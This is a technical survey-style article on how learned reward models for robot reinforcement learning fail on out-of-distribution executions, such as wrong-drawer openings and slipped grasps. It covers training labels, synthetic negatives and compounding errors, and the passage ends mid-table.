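# Out-of-distribution failures of learned rewards in robot reinforcement learning

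## Learned rewards in robot training, and what counts as out of distribution

In reinforcement learning, a robot's controller attempts a task, a reward function scores the attempt, and a training algorithm adjusts the controller so that high-scoring attempts become more frequent. Engineers traditionally wrote the reward function by hand, but researchers now often use a reward model, a neural network that scores an attempt from camera images and a description of the task. Reward models learn mostly from successful attempts. If an attempt is unlike the training data, the model may give a failure the score of a success, and the training algorithm then makes that failure more common.

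### Opening a drawer

Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CRITICHACK*, trained a simulated robot on the instruction to open a middle drawer, with another drawer above it already partly open. The learned controller, called the policy, maps camera images and other observations to robot actions. An execution is one full attempt at the task. The simulator tracks the position of every drawer, so Luo and colleagues could sort executions exactly. An execution succeeds if the middle drawer opens at least 54 mm. If it opens less than that and the robot pulls the upper drawer more than 20 mm further out, the execution is a wrong-object failure, meaning the robot performed the right action on an object that the instruction did not name. The remaining executions are other failures, most of which make little progress. Each training run had 40 rounds of 126 executions, so 5,040 executions needed a score.

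Tian, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *Position*, write down what such training tries to achieve. Let $c$ be the instruction, $o_{1:T}$ the observations from one execution, $\pi_\phi$ the policy with adjustable parameters $\phi$, and $R_\theta$ the reward model with parameters $\theta$. Training looks for

$$\phi^* = \arg\max_{\phi}\; \mathbb{E}_{o_{1:T}\sim P(\cdot\mid o_0,\pi_\phi)}\big[R_\theta(o_{1:T};c)\big].$$

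The objective is to find the policy whose own executions, starting from the first observation $o_0$, earn the highest reward on average. Training adjusts $\phi$, which affects the distribution over executions. If the reward is frozen, meaning that nobody updates it while the policy trains, $\theta$ stays constant, and training can raise the average only by changing which executions occur. An ordinary image classifier's answers, by contrast, don't affect which photograph it sees next.

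For the drawer the average splits into three parts,

$$J = p_S\,r_S + p_W\,r_W + p_N\,r_N,$$

where $p$ is the share of successes, wrong-object failures and other failures among the policy's executions and $r$ is the mean score of each group. A reward of 1 for success and 0 for everything else leaves one route to a higher $J$, namely more successes. Now take invented scores of 0.8 for successes, 0.7 for wrong-object failures and 0.1 for the rest. Turning ten in every hundred executions from other failures into successes raises $J$ by 0.07, and turning the same ten into wrong-object failures raises it by 0.06. The algorithm has nearly as much to gain from the wrong drawer as from the right one. Scores like these do occur: Luo and colleagues show an execution that opens the upper drawer and that Robometer, a reward model published in 2026, scores as highly as one that opens the drawer requested.

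### From hand-written rewards to learned ones

The 54 mm test takes almost no effort to run in a simulator. Roboticists call a true-or-false test on the final state a goal predicate. It needs the object's exact position. *No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026), a survey of about 150 methods for checking robot behaviour, explains that this confines it to simulation, because a physics engine reports the position, whereas a camera system only estimates it. A laboratory can bolt a sensor to a real drawer, but the resulting reward works only for that drawer.

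The labour also grows with the number of tasks. A typical hand-written reward combines a distance to the target with a success condition, such as a bowl resting on a plate with the gripper open. Liang, Lin and colleagues (2026) point out in *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* that an engineer must specify both again for each new task. Language models can write the reward code instead. Eureka, for example, generates reward programs, trains a policy with each and keeps the best. But these programs still read variables that somebody has to supply, which is why Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning*, consider them practical in simulators and instrumented set-ups but less suitable for open real scenes. Some requirements are also hard to express in code, such as not tearing a napkin while folding it, an example from Tian and colleagues.

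Hand-written rewards also have errors. A goal predicate checks only the final state, so a robot can satisfy it without doing the task. Reward hacking, in which a policy gains high reward without doing what the designer wanted, therefore predates learned rewards and would still happen without them. A learned reward adds a large class of errors that are not written in the code, so nobody can find them by reading it.

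Liang and colleagues sort 114 learned rewards by what they estimate. The drawer example again shows how these rewards differ. Suppose the robot has pulled the middle drawer 30 mm, a little over half the required distance.

A success detector should classify the task as not done. Luo and colleagues used Robometer as a success detector. The model receives eight frames from an execution, and the probability of success it predicts at the last frame becomes the reward. Some models grade an execution instead of estimating whether it succeeded. RoboReward, which is also used in the drawer experiments, gives grades from 1 to 5.

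A progress score estimates how much of the task is complete at each moment, here perhaps 0.55. Several methods obtain it from a vision-language model (VLM), a large model trained on images and text, without further training. GVL gives a VLM the frames of a video in shuffled order and asks for a completion percentage for each, so that the model cannot just increase the percentage with the frame number. TOPReward asks a VLM whether the task is complete and uses the probability of the answer "true" as the score. Progress is attractive as a reward because it gives the policy feedback long before the first success. If the reward at each step is the change in progress, $p_{t+1}-p_t$, the rewards over a whole execution add up to $p_T-p_0$, the final score minus the initial one. Errors in the intermediate scores therefore cancel, but an error in the final score remains in the total.

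Other models learn from preferences. A person or a VLM compares two executions, and the reward model learns a utility $u$ for each such that

$$P(\tau_1 \succ \tau_2)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(u(\tau_1)-u(\tau_2))}}.$$

This is the Bradley–Terry model. The half-open drawer should get a higher utility than an execution in which the gripper never reached the handle. Only differences enter the formula, so a utility of 2 means nothing on its own. Liang and colleagues add that the utilities are meaningful only as an ordering of items like those compared in training.

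Value estimates predict the time still needed to finish a task, as the model RynnValue does in seconds, or the reward that a particular policy can still expect. These estimates can differ from progress scores. If the gripper slips and the drawer rolls shut, a progress score should drop to zero, but the expected reward may stay high for a policy that usually recovers from a slip. An estimate of expected reward also goes out of date when the policy changes, even if the images do not.

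Many recent systems combine these outputs. Robometer, for example, returns progress, success and preference from one network. "Reward" therefore covers several quantities, and a model can be accurate on one and poor on another.

### Three ways to be unfamiliar

A reward model takes an execution and an instruction as input, and a query is out of distribution when its combination of the two is unlike those in the training data. The scene may be unfamiliar, with a different cabinet, a lower camera or another make of arm. The instruction may be unfamiliar if it specifies which drawer to open and the training instructions only said "open the drawer". The behaviour may also be unfamiliar, even when the scene and instruction are common in the training data. For example, the gripper may scrape along the front of the drawer, or pull the drawer out and then bump it shut.

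Zhang and colleagues make a similar division in their review of how researchers test progress models: new tasks and instructions, new viewpoints and scenes, new robot bodies, and imperfect execution, which they call the most demanding. Real policies fail, retry, undo their own work and finish subtasks in unusual orders. A test built from smooth successes cannot distinguish a model that tracks the task from one that tracks elapsed time.

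The categories overlap. A robot that knocks over a cup, for example, changes the scene through its behaviour. A wrong-object failure, such as opening the wrong drawer, is even harder to classify. The model's successful examples include the motion of pulling a drawer open, but not paired with an instruction that names a different drawer.

Behaviour is the main concern here because training on the objective above is meant to change it, whereas an operator can hold the camera position and the instruction fixed throughout. The change in behaviour also undermines statistical safeguards such as conformal prediction, a common way to attach an error margin to a model's output. Conformal prediction sets the margin at, say, the 95th percentile of the errors on held-out executions with known outcomes. The margin then covers 95% of later cases, provided that these come from the same distribution as the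 held-out ones. As Wan and colleagues note, training a policy against the score changes that distribution, so a correction made once stops holding after the next round of training.

*GIFT* (Amin, Dennler and Bobu, 2026), a study of rewards that robots learn from human demonstrations, distinguishes two possible causes of a wrong score on an unfamiliar execution. In reward misspecification, the model has learned a rule that fits the demonstrations but differs from what the person meant. For example, someone repeatedly keeps a coffee cup away from a laptop, and the robot learns to avoid laptops, when the point was to keep liquids away from anything water can damage. In out-of-distribution misgeneralisation, the model has the right preference within its training data but gives arbitrary values outside it. A reward learned from packing a paintbrush may return almost any number for packing molding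 clay, though both are art supplies and belong in the same bag.

Amin and colleagues study new objects and layouts, with a reward that is a weighted sum of features such as the distance from gripper to object. The distinction also applies to behaviour. If the named drawer was the one that moved in every training example, then "a drawer slid out" fits the data as well as "the named drawer slid out". A model that learns the looser rule will reward the wrong drawer every time, so a policy can easily find and repeat the error. More successes of the same sort will not correct it; that requires examples to which the two rules give different scores. A model without such a rule may instead return an erratic score when, for instance, the arm ends in a posture that no demonstration contains. These scores can be too high or too low, but training reinforces behaviour that scored high, so the policy learns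 the behaviour that was overestimated.

A single false positive, a failed execution that the model scores like a success, is seldom enough to tell which of the two produced it. It is not even enough to establish that the execution was out of distribution, since models also make mistakes on familiar inputs. Telling the difference requires checking whether the errors follow a pattern over many executions.

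The remedy that Amin and colleagues propose also illustrates why a method that helps with unfamiliar scenes may not help with unfamiliar behaviour. It uses a language model to match each new object to a training object with the same role, such as clay to a paintbrush, and then applies the old reward. It does not change continuous quantities such as the robot's pose, so a motion outside the training distribution is still outside it when the reward is computed.

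### Uses of a reward model, and the pressure each one exerts

How much a scoring error matters depends on how the score is used. Wan and colleagues distinguish four uses, mainly by whether the scored executions come from a process that searches for high scores.

| Use | Source of the executions | Effect of a false positive |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering data | An existing collection, recorded without reference to the score | A failure enters the training set |
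| Choosing among candidates | Several proposed actions, or several finished policies | The robot takes a bad action, or developers release the worse policy |
| Monitoring | A policy at work, with milliseconds to decide | The robot carries on into a failure and may damage hardware |
| Training a policy | The policy that the score is changing | The policy learns to repeat the failure |

Reward-model errors do the least harm in filtering. The executions already exist when the model scores them, so the share of bad ones that pass the filter depends on the model's ordinary error rate, which a developer can measure on a labelled sample. Liang and colleagues add that filtering and selection need only a correct ordering of whole executions. Scores that are all too high by the same amount therefore do no harm in either use.

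A robot that generates $K$ candidate actions and performs the one with the highest score favours candidates that the model overrates. If one candidate in a hundred wrongly receives a top score, independently of the others, at least one such candidate appears in about 10% of decisions with ten candidates and about 63% with a hundred. Wan and colleagues somewhat understate this effect when they group choosing among candidates with filtering, on the ground that the candidates are generated without access to the score and that errors average out. The effect is limited, though, because the policy that proposes the candidates stays the same.

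The two surveys differ on monitoring. Wan and colleagues group it with training, as a use in which a search can expose the regions where the score is wrong. Liang and colleagues hold that monitoring requires less of the model than training does, but more than filtering, because the model must detect a failure as it happens. Much of the disagreement can be resolved by separating policies trained against the monitor from those that were not. A frozen policy does not search for the monitor's blind spots, so a margin measured on its executions can remain valid as long as conditions stay the same. The margin may not hold for a policy that gains reward by keeping the alarm silent, because training can push that policy toward the blind spots.

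Training on a learned reward can make the reward's errors more frequent, which selecting among candidate actions does not do. In the candidate example, the overrated action remains one in a hundred however often the robot chooses. In training, each round can make that action more common, until a rare error accounts for a large part of what the policy does. Average accuracy on a fixed set of executions is a poor measure of this risk, because the set contains the error at its original frequency. Liang and colleagues compared 27 evaluators on real robot videos and found that the strongest were good enough for filtering and selection, but none were good enough for training. Wan and colleagues report that none of the accuracy figures they collected came from executions produced by searching for high scores.

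## What reward models learn from mostly successful data

A reward model needs a target score for each frame or execution in its training data, and successful demonstrations provide one almost for free. If a demonstration has $T$ frames and ends with the task complete, frame $t$ gets the label

$$p_t=\frac{t}{T}.$$

*ReWiND* (Zhang, Luo et al., 2025) and *ROBOMETER* (Liang, Korkmaz et al., 2026) train on this label. *SOLE-R1* (Schroeder, Weng et al., 2026) uses $(t-1)/(T-1)$ for real video, which is nearly the same but starts at 0. Both labels can be computed without looking at the drawer.

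The label is correct only if the recording stops when the task is done, but operators often keep recording. Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues therefore watched ten executions from each data source, marked the frame at which the task was complete, and set a cutoff for the source. The cutoffs range from 70% to 100% of the recording, and every frame after the cutoff gets the label 1.

### Three rules that fit the same labels

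Take a ten-frame demonstration of the drawer task. The robot reaches for the handle in frames 1 to 4, grips it in frame 5, and then pulls the drawer out by 12 mm per frame. At least three rules reproduce the labels exactly:

- The clock rule adds 0.1 per frame.
- The arm rule measures how far the hand has come along its usual path, to the handle and back out.
- The state rule gives up to 0.5 for reaching and gripping the handle, and 0.1 more for each 12 mm that the drawer opens.

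Now suppose that the gripper slips off the handle at frame 6 and the arm finishes its pull with nothing in its grip.

| Frame | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstration: drawer opening (mm) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 12 | 24 | 36 | 48 | 60 |
| Demonstration: label | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| Slip: drawer opening (mm) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
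| Slip: clock rule | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| Slip: arm rule | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| Slip: state rule | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 | ≤0.5 | ≤0.5 | ≤0.5 | ≤0.5 | ≤0.5 |

The clock rule and the arm rule give the failure a perfect final score. All three rules have zero error on the demonstration, so the labels don't favor the state rule over the other two.

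The clock rule works only if demonstrations run at similar speeds, because frame 5 is halfway through a ten-frame recording but only a quarter of the way through a twenty-frame one. Speeds are often similar enough. *Is Your Robot's Memory Just a Clock?* (2026), a study of policies rather than reward models, tested how well elapsed time alone predicts the number of repetitions a demonstrator has completed. It was right 89% of the time on one task and 80% on another, about twice as often as a guess that ignored time. The demonstrations also contained almost no idle stretches, so they had few examples of time passing without progress.

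Whether a reward model relies on elapsed time depends partly on its inputs. Zhang, Luo and colleagues tested a version of ReWiND that received the position of every frame. Its scores followed time more closely on successful demonstrations of unseen tasks, with a rank correlation of 0.85 against 0.79 for the standard model. But it was worse at ranking failures, near-successes and successes in the right order, with a correlation of 0.71 against the standard model's 0.82. They suspect that the model had learned to raise its score whatever the images showed, so the standard ReWiND marks the position of only the first frame.

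There is also evidence that a model trained on time labels does not always learn to track elapsed time. *Rethink Before You Execute* (2026) trained a monitor with time labels on mirrored sequences, in which the same scene recurs with a different label. The monitor could have fitted the labels using the step number, which it received as an input, but its predictions did not correlate with them. It evidently relied on the images. The paper concludes that time labels are valid when every moment of a task looks different from every other.

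That result doesn't rule out a model that judges progress by the arm's position. The arm is also in a different place in each frame of the drawer demonstration, so an image-based model can fit the labels without checking the drawer. Time labels alone teach a model little about failure, whichever cue it uses. Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues trained a progress-only version of Robometer on 1,709 successful demonstrations from LIBERO, a simulated set of household tasks. On unseen tasks, its scores had a correlation of 0.96 with time in successful videos, but its average final score for successes was only 0.11 higher than for failures.

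Time labels are also inconsistent between demonstrations. If a second operator fumbles and grips the handle at frame 15 of 20, the gripped handle gets 0.75 instead of 0.5. The labels keep rising even if the operator loses the handle and has to grip it again. *UR-VC* (2026) finds similar-looking states in different demonstrations and combines their labels. This gives the gripped handle a more consistent score, but it cannot supply a label for a state that no demonstration reached. *Event2Reward* (2026) adds an output trained to predict whether progress is rising, stable or falling over the last few frames, which $t/T$ cannot express.

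### Why public robot data contain few failures

Executions like the slip would distinguish between the three rules if correctly labeled. Public robot datasets contain few such executions, which Tian and colleagues attribute to cost, hardware safety and the needs of imitation learning.

Failed robot attempts take longer to collect than bad answers from a language model, which can produce thousands in parallel. The robot has to carry out each attempt in real time, and somebody usually has to reset the scene afterward. Some of the most informative failures, such as collisions, can also damage the robot or its surroundings, so laboratories avoid collecting many of them.

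Curators often discard the failures that do occur. Most large datasets are built for imitation learning, in which a policy copies recorded actions, so a failed demonstration would teach it to fail. For example, Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues prepared the LIBERO data with an established procedure that deletes idle steps and drops any demonstration that does not succeed on replay. Both steps make sense for training a policy, but they leave a reward model without the pauses and failures that contradict the clock rule.

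Failures are also harder to label. Applying $t/T$ to the slip would give its last frame a 1, so somebody has to judge how much of the task was complete at each moment, and the answer may rise and fall several times. The recent RoboMIND collection contains about 5,000 failures with notes on their causes, according to the survey by Liang and colleagues. These failures occurred while people were operating the robots, so they may not resemble a policy's mistakes. By comparison, Open X-Embodiment, the demonstration collection that most of these reward models draw on, has about a million executions.

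Researchers therefore often make synthetic negatives, artificial failure examples that they produce by altering successful executions.

### Reversed video

Zhang, Luo and colleagues chose this approach because collecting failures places a heavy burden on demonstrators. Their reward model trains on about five demonstrations for each of 15 to 20 tasks in the target scene, plus some 356,000 executions from Open X-Embodiment. It minimises the sum of two losses. With $c$ the instruction and $o^{\text{other}}$ a video of something unrelated, one of them is

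$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{progress}}=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big(R_\theta(o_{1:t};c)-\frac{t}{T}\Big)^2+\sum_{t=1}^{T}R_\theta(o^{\text{other}}_{1:t};c)^2,$$

which fits the time labels on matching videos and pushes the score of unrelated ones to zero. The other loss handles rewinding. It plays a demonstration forwards to a random frame $i$, then plays the preceding $k$ frames in reverse, with labels that fall:

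$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{rewind}}=\sum_{t=1}^{i}\Big(R_\theta(o_{1:t};c)-\frac{t}{T}\Big)^2+\sum_{t=1}^{k}\Big(R_\theta([o_{1:i},o_{i-1:i-t}];c)-\frac{i-t}{T}\Big)^2.$$

Rewinding the drawer demonstration by three frames from frame 7 gives a ten-frame video whose last three labels are 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4. The clock rule predicts 0.8, 0.9 and 1.0 for these frames, which adds $0.2^2+0.4^2+0.6^2=0.56$ to the loss. The arm rule predicts the labels exactly and adds nothing. Every rewound frame is copied from a success, so the positions of the hand and the drawer always match as they do in a success. Rewinding therefore penalises a model that relies on the frame count, but not one that relies only on the arm.

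Without rewinding, ReWiND's correlation on the ranking of failed, nearly successful and successful executions fell from 0.82 to 0.56. Those executions came from policies at various stages of training in a simulator, so rewinding helps with more than reversed video.

A more serious limitation is that rewound video can get the physics of failure wrong. As Liang and colleagues note, a real setback such as a drop unfolds forward in time. Zhang, Luo and colleagues use the example of a robot picking up a cup. If the video is rewound from the moment of the grasp, the robot seems to grasp the cup and drop it, which is a fair imitation of a grasp that fails at once. But if the video is rewound from later in the lift, the gripper lowers the cup to the table before the fingers open. In a real drop, the cup leaves the gripper while the hand is still in the air, and it may land on its side and roll to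 a place where no demonstration put it.

ReWiND acknowledges that some rewound videos are physically impossible, but argues that their scores shouldn't matter because such sequences will never occur while a policy trains. That is reasonable for the impossible videos, but the training data still lacks real drops.

SOLE-R1, a VLM that writes out its reasoning before it gives a progress score, also trains on reversed video. Schroeder and colleagues reverse segments at one or more points in a real demonstration and let each reversed frame keep the label of its original. They then give another VLM the frames and the label, and ask it to write an explanation of what changed. SOLE-R1 first learns to imitate these explanations. In a second stage, reinforcement learning rewards it for a prediction $\hat p$ close to the label $p$, through the term

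$$r_{\text{acc}}=\alpha\, e^{-|\hat p-p|/\tau},$$

where $\alpha$ and $\tau$ set the size of the reward and how quickly it falls with the error. On real video, $p$ still comes from elapsed time. The explanations do not check it independently, because the VLM that wrote them already had the label. If a demonstrator paused, the VLM received a higher number for an unchanged scene and had to account for it.

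### Shortened videos and changed instructions

In *RoboReward*, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) leave the frames in order and change either where the video ends or which instruction goes with it. Their model scores whole executions from 1 (no change relevant to the goal) to 5 (every requirement met). They take up to 1,200 demonstrations from each dataset in Open X-Embodiment and give each one a 5.

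Clipping cuts a demonstration at set fractions of its length and keeps the instruction. The drawer video that stops at frame 7 becomes an example of partial completion, which teaches the model that gripping the handle is not the same as opening the drawer. But the arm rule also grades this clip correctly, because the clip stops with the arm in mid-pull. Clipped successes don't include examples of a robot that goes through the whole motion and achieves nothing.

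To change the instruction, a VLM first describes the video, a language model then proposes other tasks that the same behaviour would fail or only partly complete, and a final VLM check rejects poor examples. For example, a video of a robot putting a pepper into a pot earns partial credit if the new instruction is to put the pepper on a shelf, because the robot did handle the pepper, but no credit if the new instruction is to clean the pot.

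Changing the instruction addresses wrong-object failures more directly than altering the frames does. If a video of the middle drawer opening is paired with an instruction to open the top one, the rule "a drawer slid out" labels it a success, while the rule "the named drawer slid out" labels it a failure. ReWiND's unrelated videos and the mismatched pairs in Robometer's training are cruder versions of this idea, because a model can reject a video of somebody folding a towel, paired with a drawer instruction, without checking which drawer moved.

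Changing only the instruction is limited because the video still shows a robot competently completing a task, with no slipped grasps or spills. Liang and colleagues add that such examples teach a model to tell one task from another, but an attempt that puts the right object in the wrong place may differ from a success in only one spatial relation.

Lee and colleagues combined these examples with RoboArena, a collection of real attempts by robot policies graded by human evaluators, for a total of 45,072 training examples. When they removed the synthetic negatives, the smaller model's average error on the whole test set rose from 0.845 grades to 1.450. Removing only the clipped videos raised the error to 1.075. But on the RoboArena part of the test, the error was slightly lower without the synthetic negatives (0.797) than with them (0.806).

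Lee and colleagues conclude that failures from RoboArena, which uses one type of robot, are too narrow, and that synthetic negatives widen the coverage. That is plausible, but the rest of the test set comes from Open X-Embodiment, where every original execution succeeded, so its failures were also made by clipping executions and changing instructions. A model trained on those two alterations should be better at recognising them. The part of the test set with natural failures shows no gain, but the model had already trained on real RoboArena failures, so synthetic ones had less to add.

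### Failures from policies and simulators

Real-world failures are a small minority even in RBM-1M, Robometer's training set, which deliberately includes failures. The dataset has 1,059,370 executions from people and 21 types of robot. About 140,000 of them (13%) come from sources that Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues class as a mixture of successes and failures. Simulators produced about 102,000 of these, leaving about 38,000 from real robots (3.6% of the whole dataset). Those 38,000 still include successes, though RoboReward's training set, which is also part of RBM-1M, adds some real-world failures.

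The data's outcome labels can also be unreliable. In one source, SOAR, a VLM supervised and labelled the executions. When Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues used a second VLM to look for wrong labels and impossible tasks, it rejected 45% of the executions.

Comparisons make it possible to use failures without estimating how much of the task each one completed. The network reads two executions and an instruction, and outputs a number $s$ that should be high if the first execution is the better one. With $y=1$ when it is and $y=0$ when it is not, the loss is

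$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{pref}}=-\big[y\log\sigma(s)+(1-y)\log(1-\sigma(s))\big],\qquad \sigma(s)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-s}}.$$

A demonstration ranks above a failure at the same task, a video of the right task ranks above a video of a different task, and a forward segment ranks above its rewound version. Robometer always receives eight frames from each execution, so it cannot use length as a sign of quality.

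In a comparison between a successful execution and the slip, the arm moves the same way in both and only the drawer differs. Reversed and clipped demonstrations never provide that contrast. But the comparison records only that the slip is worse, not how much worse it is or that the trouble began at frame 6.

Robometer's comparison loss trains a different output from the one that rewards a policy. The progress and success outputs have their own losses. On demonstrations, the progress loss uses the target $t/T$, the frame's position as a fraction of the demonstration's length. It generally skips failures. The success target on a demonstration is 0 before completion and 1 afterwards, so it also depends on the frame's position. A failure without a progress label can therefore affect the progress score only through the parts of the network that the outputs share. Training on comparisons does improve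 the progress score somewhat. When Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues added comparisons made from the same 1,709 successful LIBERO demonstrations, the gap between final scores for successes and failures grew from 0.11 to 0.22.

For simulated executions, Schroeder and colleagues avoid time labels altogether. They take a demonstration from RoboCasa, a simulator of kitchen tasks, and replace a stretch of it with random actions. The robot then either stops or moves back to a later point in the demonstration. Because the simulator reports every position, they can compute progress from two distances: $d^{\text{hand}}_t$ between gripper and object, and $d^{\text{goal}}_t$ between object and goal. With a weight $\beta$ that they choose for each task,

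$$y_t=(1-\beta)\,d^{\text{hand}}_t+\beta\,d^{\text{goal}}_t,\qquad v_t=\frac{\max(y)-y_t}{\max(y)-\min(y)}.$$

In the slip, the hand moves away from the handle and the drawer does not move, so $v_t$ falls while the arm rule's output keeps rising. The drawer demonstration lacked this kind of example.

As printed, the formula takes the maximum and minimum over the trajectory it is labelling, so an execution that stops halfway would still get the top label, 1, at its best moment. Taking both values from the original demonstration would avoid this. The distances also don't account for a spill or a scratched cabinet.

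The random actions are also a limitation because they seldom resemble the mistakes a trained policy may make, such as pulling the wrong handle or closing its gripper a moment too soon. Tian and colleagues raise a related objection to altered successes in general, because each action on a deployed robot depends on the outcome of the one before, so a failure develops through the policy's responses to earlier outcomes.

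### Failures that VLMs have seen on the web

VLMs train on web data that includes plenty of spills, falls and collisions, so one might argue that a reward model that starts from a VLM does not need to train on robot failures too.

Tian and colleagues accept that VLMs have seen failures. They reply that a reward model needs robot failures, with human judgements of how bad they are, to learn which behaviour to penalise, and that web data are an imperfect substitute. A VLM may recognise spilled nuts in a photograph but have no basis for deciding how many points a robot should lose for spilling three.

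One Robometer experiment partly supports the objection. Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues replaced the VLM in Robometer with a larger version of ReWiND's network and trained it on the same LIBERO successes and failures. On unseen tasks, the VLM version scored successes 0.46 higher than failures on average, while the replacement scored them 0.02 lower. The two networks differ in design as well as pretraining, but general visual knowledge very probably accounts for part of the gap.

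The other experiment shows that this knowledge is not enough. Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues took Qwen3-VL, the VLM that Robometer starts from, and trained it directly on RoboFAC, a set of about 11,000 robot successes, failures and corrections. Its scores then tracked time fairly well in successful videos, with a correlation of 0.73, but it scored successes only 0.008 higher than failures. For Robometer, which had not trained on RoboFAC, the gap was 0.141. Both models had the same web pretraining, so the difference came from Robometer's training on robot data.

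## How exploration and accumulated errors produce unfamiliar executions

A reward model is trained mostly on the executions of skilled operators, but it has to score those of a policy that is still learning. Such a policy departs from the operators' behaviour when one small mistake leads to others. It also does so through exploration, because reinforcement learning requires trying different actions to find out which earn more reward.

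### Compounding errors

Suppose a policy learned the drawer task by copying demonstrations in which the gripper always closed around the middle of the handle. In one attempt, the gripper arrives 15 mm too far to the left. The demonstrations contain no example of what to do from there, so the next action is more likely to be wrong too. The fingers catch only the end of the handle and slip off, and the arm pulls back with nothing in its grip. Roboticists call these compounding errors because each mistake takes the robot further from the states in its training data.

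A low error rate doesn't prevent this in a long task. If a policy has a 1% chance of a mistake at every step, independently of the other steps, the chance of at least one mistake in 100 steps is

$$1-0.99^{100}\approx 0.63.$$

In one real-robot experiment, Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues allowed up to 240 steps per attempt, for which the same formula gives 91%.

The cost of a mistake depends on what the policy does afterwards. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, restate the classical result, which Ross and Bagnell had proved in an earlier paper. Let each step cost between 0 and 1, and let a task last $T$ steps. A policy $\pi$ imitates an expert $\pi^*$, and $\varepsilon$ is the probability that it chooses a different action from the expert in the states that the expert visits. The expected total costs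 then satisfy

$$\text{cost}(\pi)\;\le\;\text{cost}(\pi^*)+T^2\varepsilon.$$

The square appears because a longer task has more steps at which the first mistake can happen and more steps left for that mistake to affect. Suppose a policy has a 0.1% chance of making a mistake at each step. If it recovers from each mistake at once, it averages 0.1 bad steps in a task of 100 steps and 0.2 in a task of 200. If it never recovers, the averages are 4.9 and 18.8, so doubling the length nearly quadruples the number of bad steps.

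The quadratic bound describes the worst case, which some problems reach. Ross and colleagues also derive an extra cost of at most $uT\varepsilon$, which grows only in proportion to $T$ if $u$ stays constant. Here $\varepsilon$ is the error rate in the states that the policy itself visits, and $u$ is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over straight afterwards. If a gripper is 15 mm off, $u$ is small because an expert would move it back, but if a glass has rolled off the table, $u$ may be as large as the cost of failing the rest of the task. Later theory, such as *Provably Breaking the Quadratic Error Compounding Barrier in Imitation Learning, Optimally* (2021), improves on the quadratic rate for learners that know exactly how each action changes the state, but a robot handling real objects seldom knows this.

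Ross and colleagues proposed DAgger to lower a policy's error rate in the states it reaches when it acts. The policy runs, an expert supplies the right action for each state it reached, and the next policy trains on all the expert's actions collected so far. A frozen reward model receives no such corrections for the states the policy reaches.

Even a correct action can have the wrong result if the hardware executes it imprecisely. *Benchmarking Vision-Language-Action Models on SO-101* (Yu and Qiu, 2026) tested four policies on a low-cost tabletop arm with imprecise motors, some play in the joints and delayed commands. Three were vision-language-action models (VLAs), which build on a VLM and output robot actions. The fourth imitated demonstrations without a pretrained VLM. Yu and Qiu point out that small execution errors accumulate on this hardware, especially in long or contact-heavy tasks.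 The policies had trained on 100 demonstrations per task from the same arm, so these deviations did not come from a change of robot.

### Exploration from random and from pretrained policies

An imitating policy is trained to stay close to its demonstrations, whereas reinforcement learning varies the actions by design. How unfamiliar the resulting executions are depends on where the policy starts.

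A policy trained from scratch starts with an untrained network, so its first actions are close to random. Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues trained simulated robots from scratch to close a drawer and a microwave, using soft actor-critic, an algorithm that rewards a policy for keeping its actions varied. They set learning to start after 5,000 steps, so the robot's actions until then came from an untrained policy.

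Success is rare at this stage. Suppose opening a drawer requires the gripper to reach the handle, close on it and pull straight back, and random movement has a one-in-ten chance of completing each step once the previous one has succeeded. Then one execution in 1,000 succeeds. In the others, the arm mostly moves aimlessly in front of the cabinet, which it never does in the demonstrations.

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Stage-Transition Dense Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning*, also train policies from scratch, using a reward learned from 30 expert demonstrations per task. They add five short executions by a random policy as negative examples. These cover the beginning of training fairly well, but when a policy has learned to reach for an object but still grasps it badly, its executions resemble neither the experts' nor the random policy's.

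Researchers who work with real robots often start from a pretrained policy instead. In another experiment, Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues used $\pi_0$, a VLA that already moved a bowl from a dish rack to the table in 20% of attempts. $\pi_0$ produces its actions by transforming random noise. The training method, diffusion steering, leaves $\pi_0$ unchanged and trains a separate, smaller policy to choose the noise. The robot therefore explores only movements that $\pi_0$ can generate, which prevents most of the flailing.

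Yang and colleagues mention initialising the policy by imitation as an existing way to restrict early exploration and so protect a learned reward. This narrows the range of behaviour, but the remaining failures look more like successes. Before training, $\pi_0$ tended to collide with the dish rack or move the wrong object. On a second task, which began with putting a toy corn cob into a pot, it often dropped the corn beside the pot. That execution includes the approach, the grasp and most of the transport of a successful one, so a reward model that follows the arm's usual path may well accept it, even though the same model should easily reject random waving.

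### Missed grasps, drops, stalls and rarer failures

Yu and Qiu ran 320 attempts and assigned each failure one main cause. An unstable grasp fails to pick up the object or lets it slip. In a repetition loop, the policy repeats movements without getting closer to the goal. In a state mismatch, it continues as though a failed step had worked, for example by moving an empty gripper to the destination. A precision misalignment is a nearly correct execution that misses a tight tolerance, such as a pen that does not enter its holder. Unstable grasps and repetition loops, grouped as "unstable execution", were together the main source of failure for all four policies.

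Assigning one cause to each failure hides how one problem leads to another. The empty-handed pull at the drawer is a state mismatch, but it began with an unstable grasp. Liang and colleagues instead followed executions over time. Their benchmark, RRM-Bench-1K, contains 1,117 videos of learned policies working on real robots, with several camera views of many executions. Annotators marked the events that brought the task closer to completion or undid earlier work, and rules converted these events into a completion score for each moment. The score changed 17,381 times between frames one second apart, and 1,702 of those changes were decreases.

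| Event behind the fall | Falls | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Failed attempt | 863 | 50.7% |
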